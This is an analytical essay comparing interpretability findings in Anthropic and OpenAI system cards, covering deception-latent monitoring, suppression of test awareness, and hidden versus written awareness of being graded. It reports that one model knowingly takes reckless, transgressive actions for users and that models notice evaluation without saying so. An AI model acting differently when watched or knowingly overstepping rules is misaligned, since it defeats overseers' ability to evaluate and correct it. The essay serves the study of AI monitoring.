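A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers both tests of behaviour and white-box analysis, which examines the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of the card, describes three main tools: a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, directions in the model's activity that represent emotions, and a tool that describes the activity in words. The last tool can produce false descriptions, but Anthropic treated consistent mentions of the same thing as solid evidence.

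Anthropic also used the sparse autoencoder to monitor training. An automated system looked for latents associated with concepts such as deception and flagged transcripts in which their activity reached the 99th percentile (*Section 4b* of the same summary). This is a sensible way to choose transcripts for people to read. But the threshold is relative, so the number of flagged transcripts is a poor measure of how often the model deceives anyone, and we can't use it to tell whether another model is more honest.

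Researchers also use interpretability to test for specific problems. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a test in which Anthropic suppressed signs of unspoken test awareness to see whether Mythos Preview behaved differently, much like the earlier test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This could matter a great deal for safety, because a model that knows it is breaking a rule needs a different remedy from one that has misunderstood the rule. But the conclusion depends on researchers having labelled the model's internal activity correctly.

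Anthropic relies on behaviour to compare models. Its announcement of Fable 5 bases its main claim about alignment on an automated assessment, in which Mythos 5 showed about as little misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Readers can compare those scores, but they have no similar score for how well Anthropic's researchers understand each model's internals.

Comparing results between companies is harder still, even when the measurements sound alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "verbalized metagaming", a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic also looks for awareness that the model doesn't express. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, reports from the Fable 5 card that about 24% of training episodes in some coding environments showed hidden awareness of being graded, which the model almost never put in writing. A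 measure based only on written reasoning would have missed nearly all of these episodes.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. This figure and Anthropic's 24% don't show that Astra notices tests more often than Fable 5, because Anthropic's comes from training episodes in environments where cheating the grader was a high risk, and Apollo's comes from a different set of samples. Knowing that a grader will score some code also differs from suspecting a safety test.

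Outsiders can't remove these differences by running the same internal measurement on both models, because the models are private. Even a developer may struggle to compare its own models this way, since sparse autoencoders trained on different models have different latents.

### Do safety decisions need comparable results?

Lan and colleagues write that many findings go unused in areas such as medical AI and autonomous systems because nobody can certify that they are valid. When two credible papers contradict each other, a hospital or regulator has no standard way to decide between them. Barez and colleagues list a related danger, false confidence based on a partial or mistaken understanding of a model.

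An invented example shows how incomparable measurements could lead to a bad decision. Model A notices that it is being graded in 24% of episodes but writes this down in only 1% of all episodes. Model B notices in 5% and always writes it down. If both developers report only written awareness, A looks five times better than B, although it notices almost five times as often. If A's developer reports hidden awareness and B's reports written awareness, the published figures rank the models correctly, but only by chance, and a regulator could not know that.

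This harm is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The dispute about shuffles involved a toy network and no safety decision. Findings may also go unused because models are private or simpler methods work better. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not a conflict between interpretability metrics.

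The opposing view is that safety decisions depend on whether a tool catches a real problem. If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested makes it misbehave more, the developer has learned something important whether or not anyone else uses the same tool or agrees on a faithfulness score. This is largely why leading teams have turned to practical tasks. A shared metric also doesn't guarantee useful work, as Google DeepMind's team found with sparse autoencoders.

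This view is convincing for problems that researchers already know about, but weaker for problems nobody has found yet, because there is nothing to check the tool against. In a note added to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its behavioural tests does not establish reliability across settings. To judge a tool that has found nothing, a developer needs to know how often it has missed problems in other models, and that requires results that can be combined across teams.

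Fragmentation can also have benefits. The dispute about shuffles supports the argument from psychology that varied measures can strengthen a finding. Wu and colleagues prove that if a neuron's weights have both the matrix property and the coset property, they must have the structure the new explanation describes. Neither property is enough on its own. If Stander and colleagues had only reused the earlier metrics, they might have confirmed the matrix account and never looked for cosets.

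However, that benefit depended on sharing almost everything except the metric. A hidden-awareness score for Claude and a written-awareness score for GPT-6 can't be used to support or correct each other, because they come from different models in different situations. Developers could get some of the same benefit without agreeing on a metric by letting outside testers apply several metrics to the same model and transcripts.
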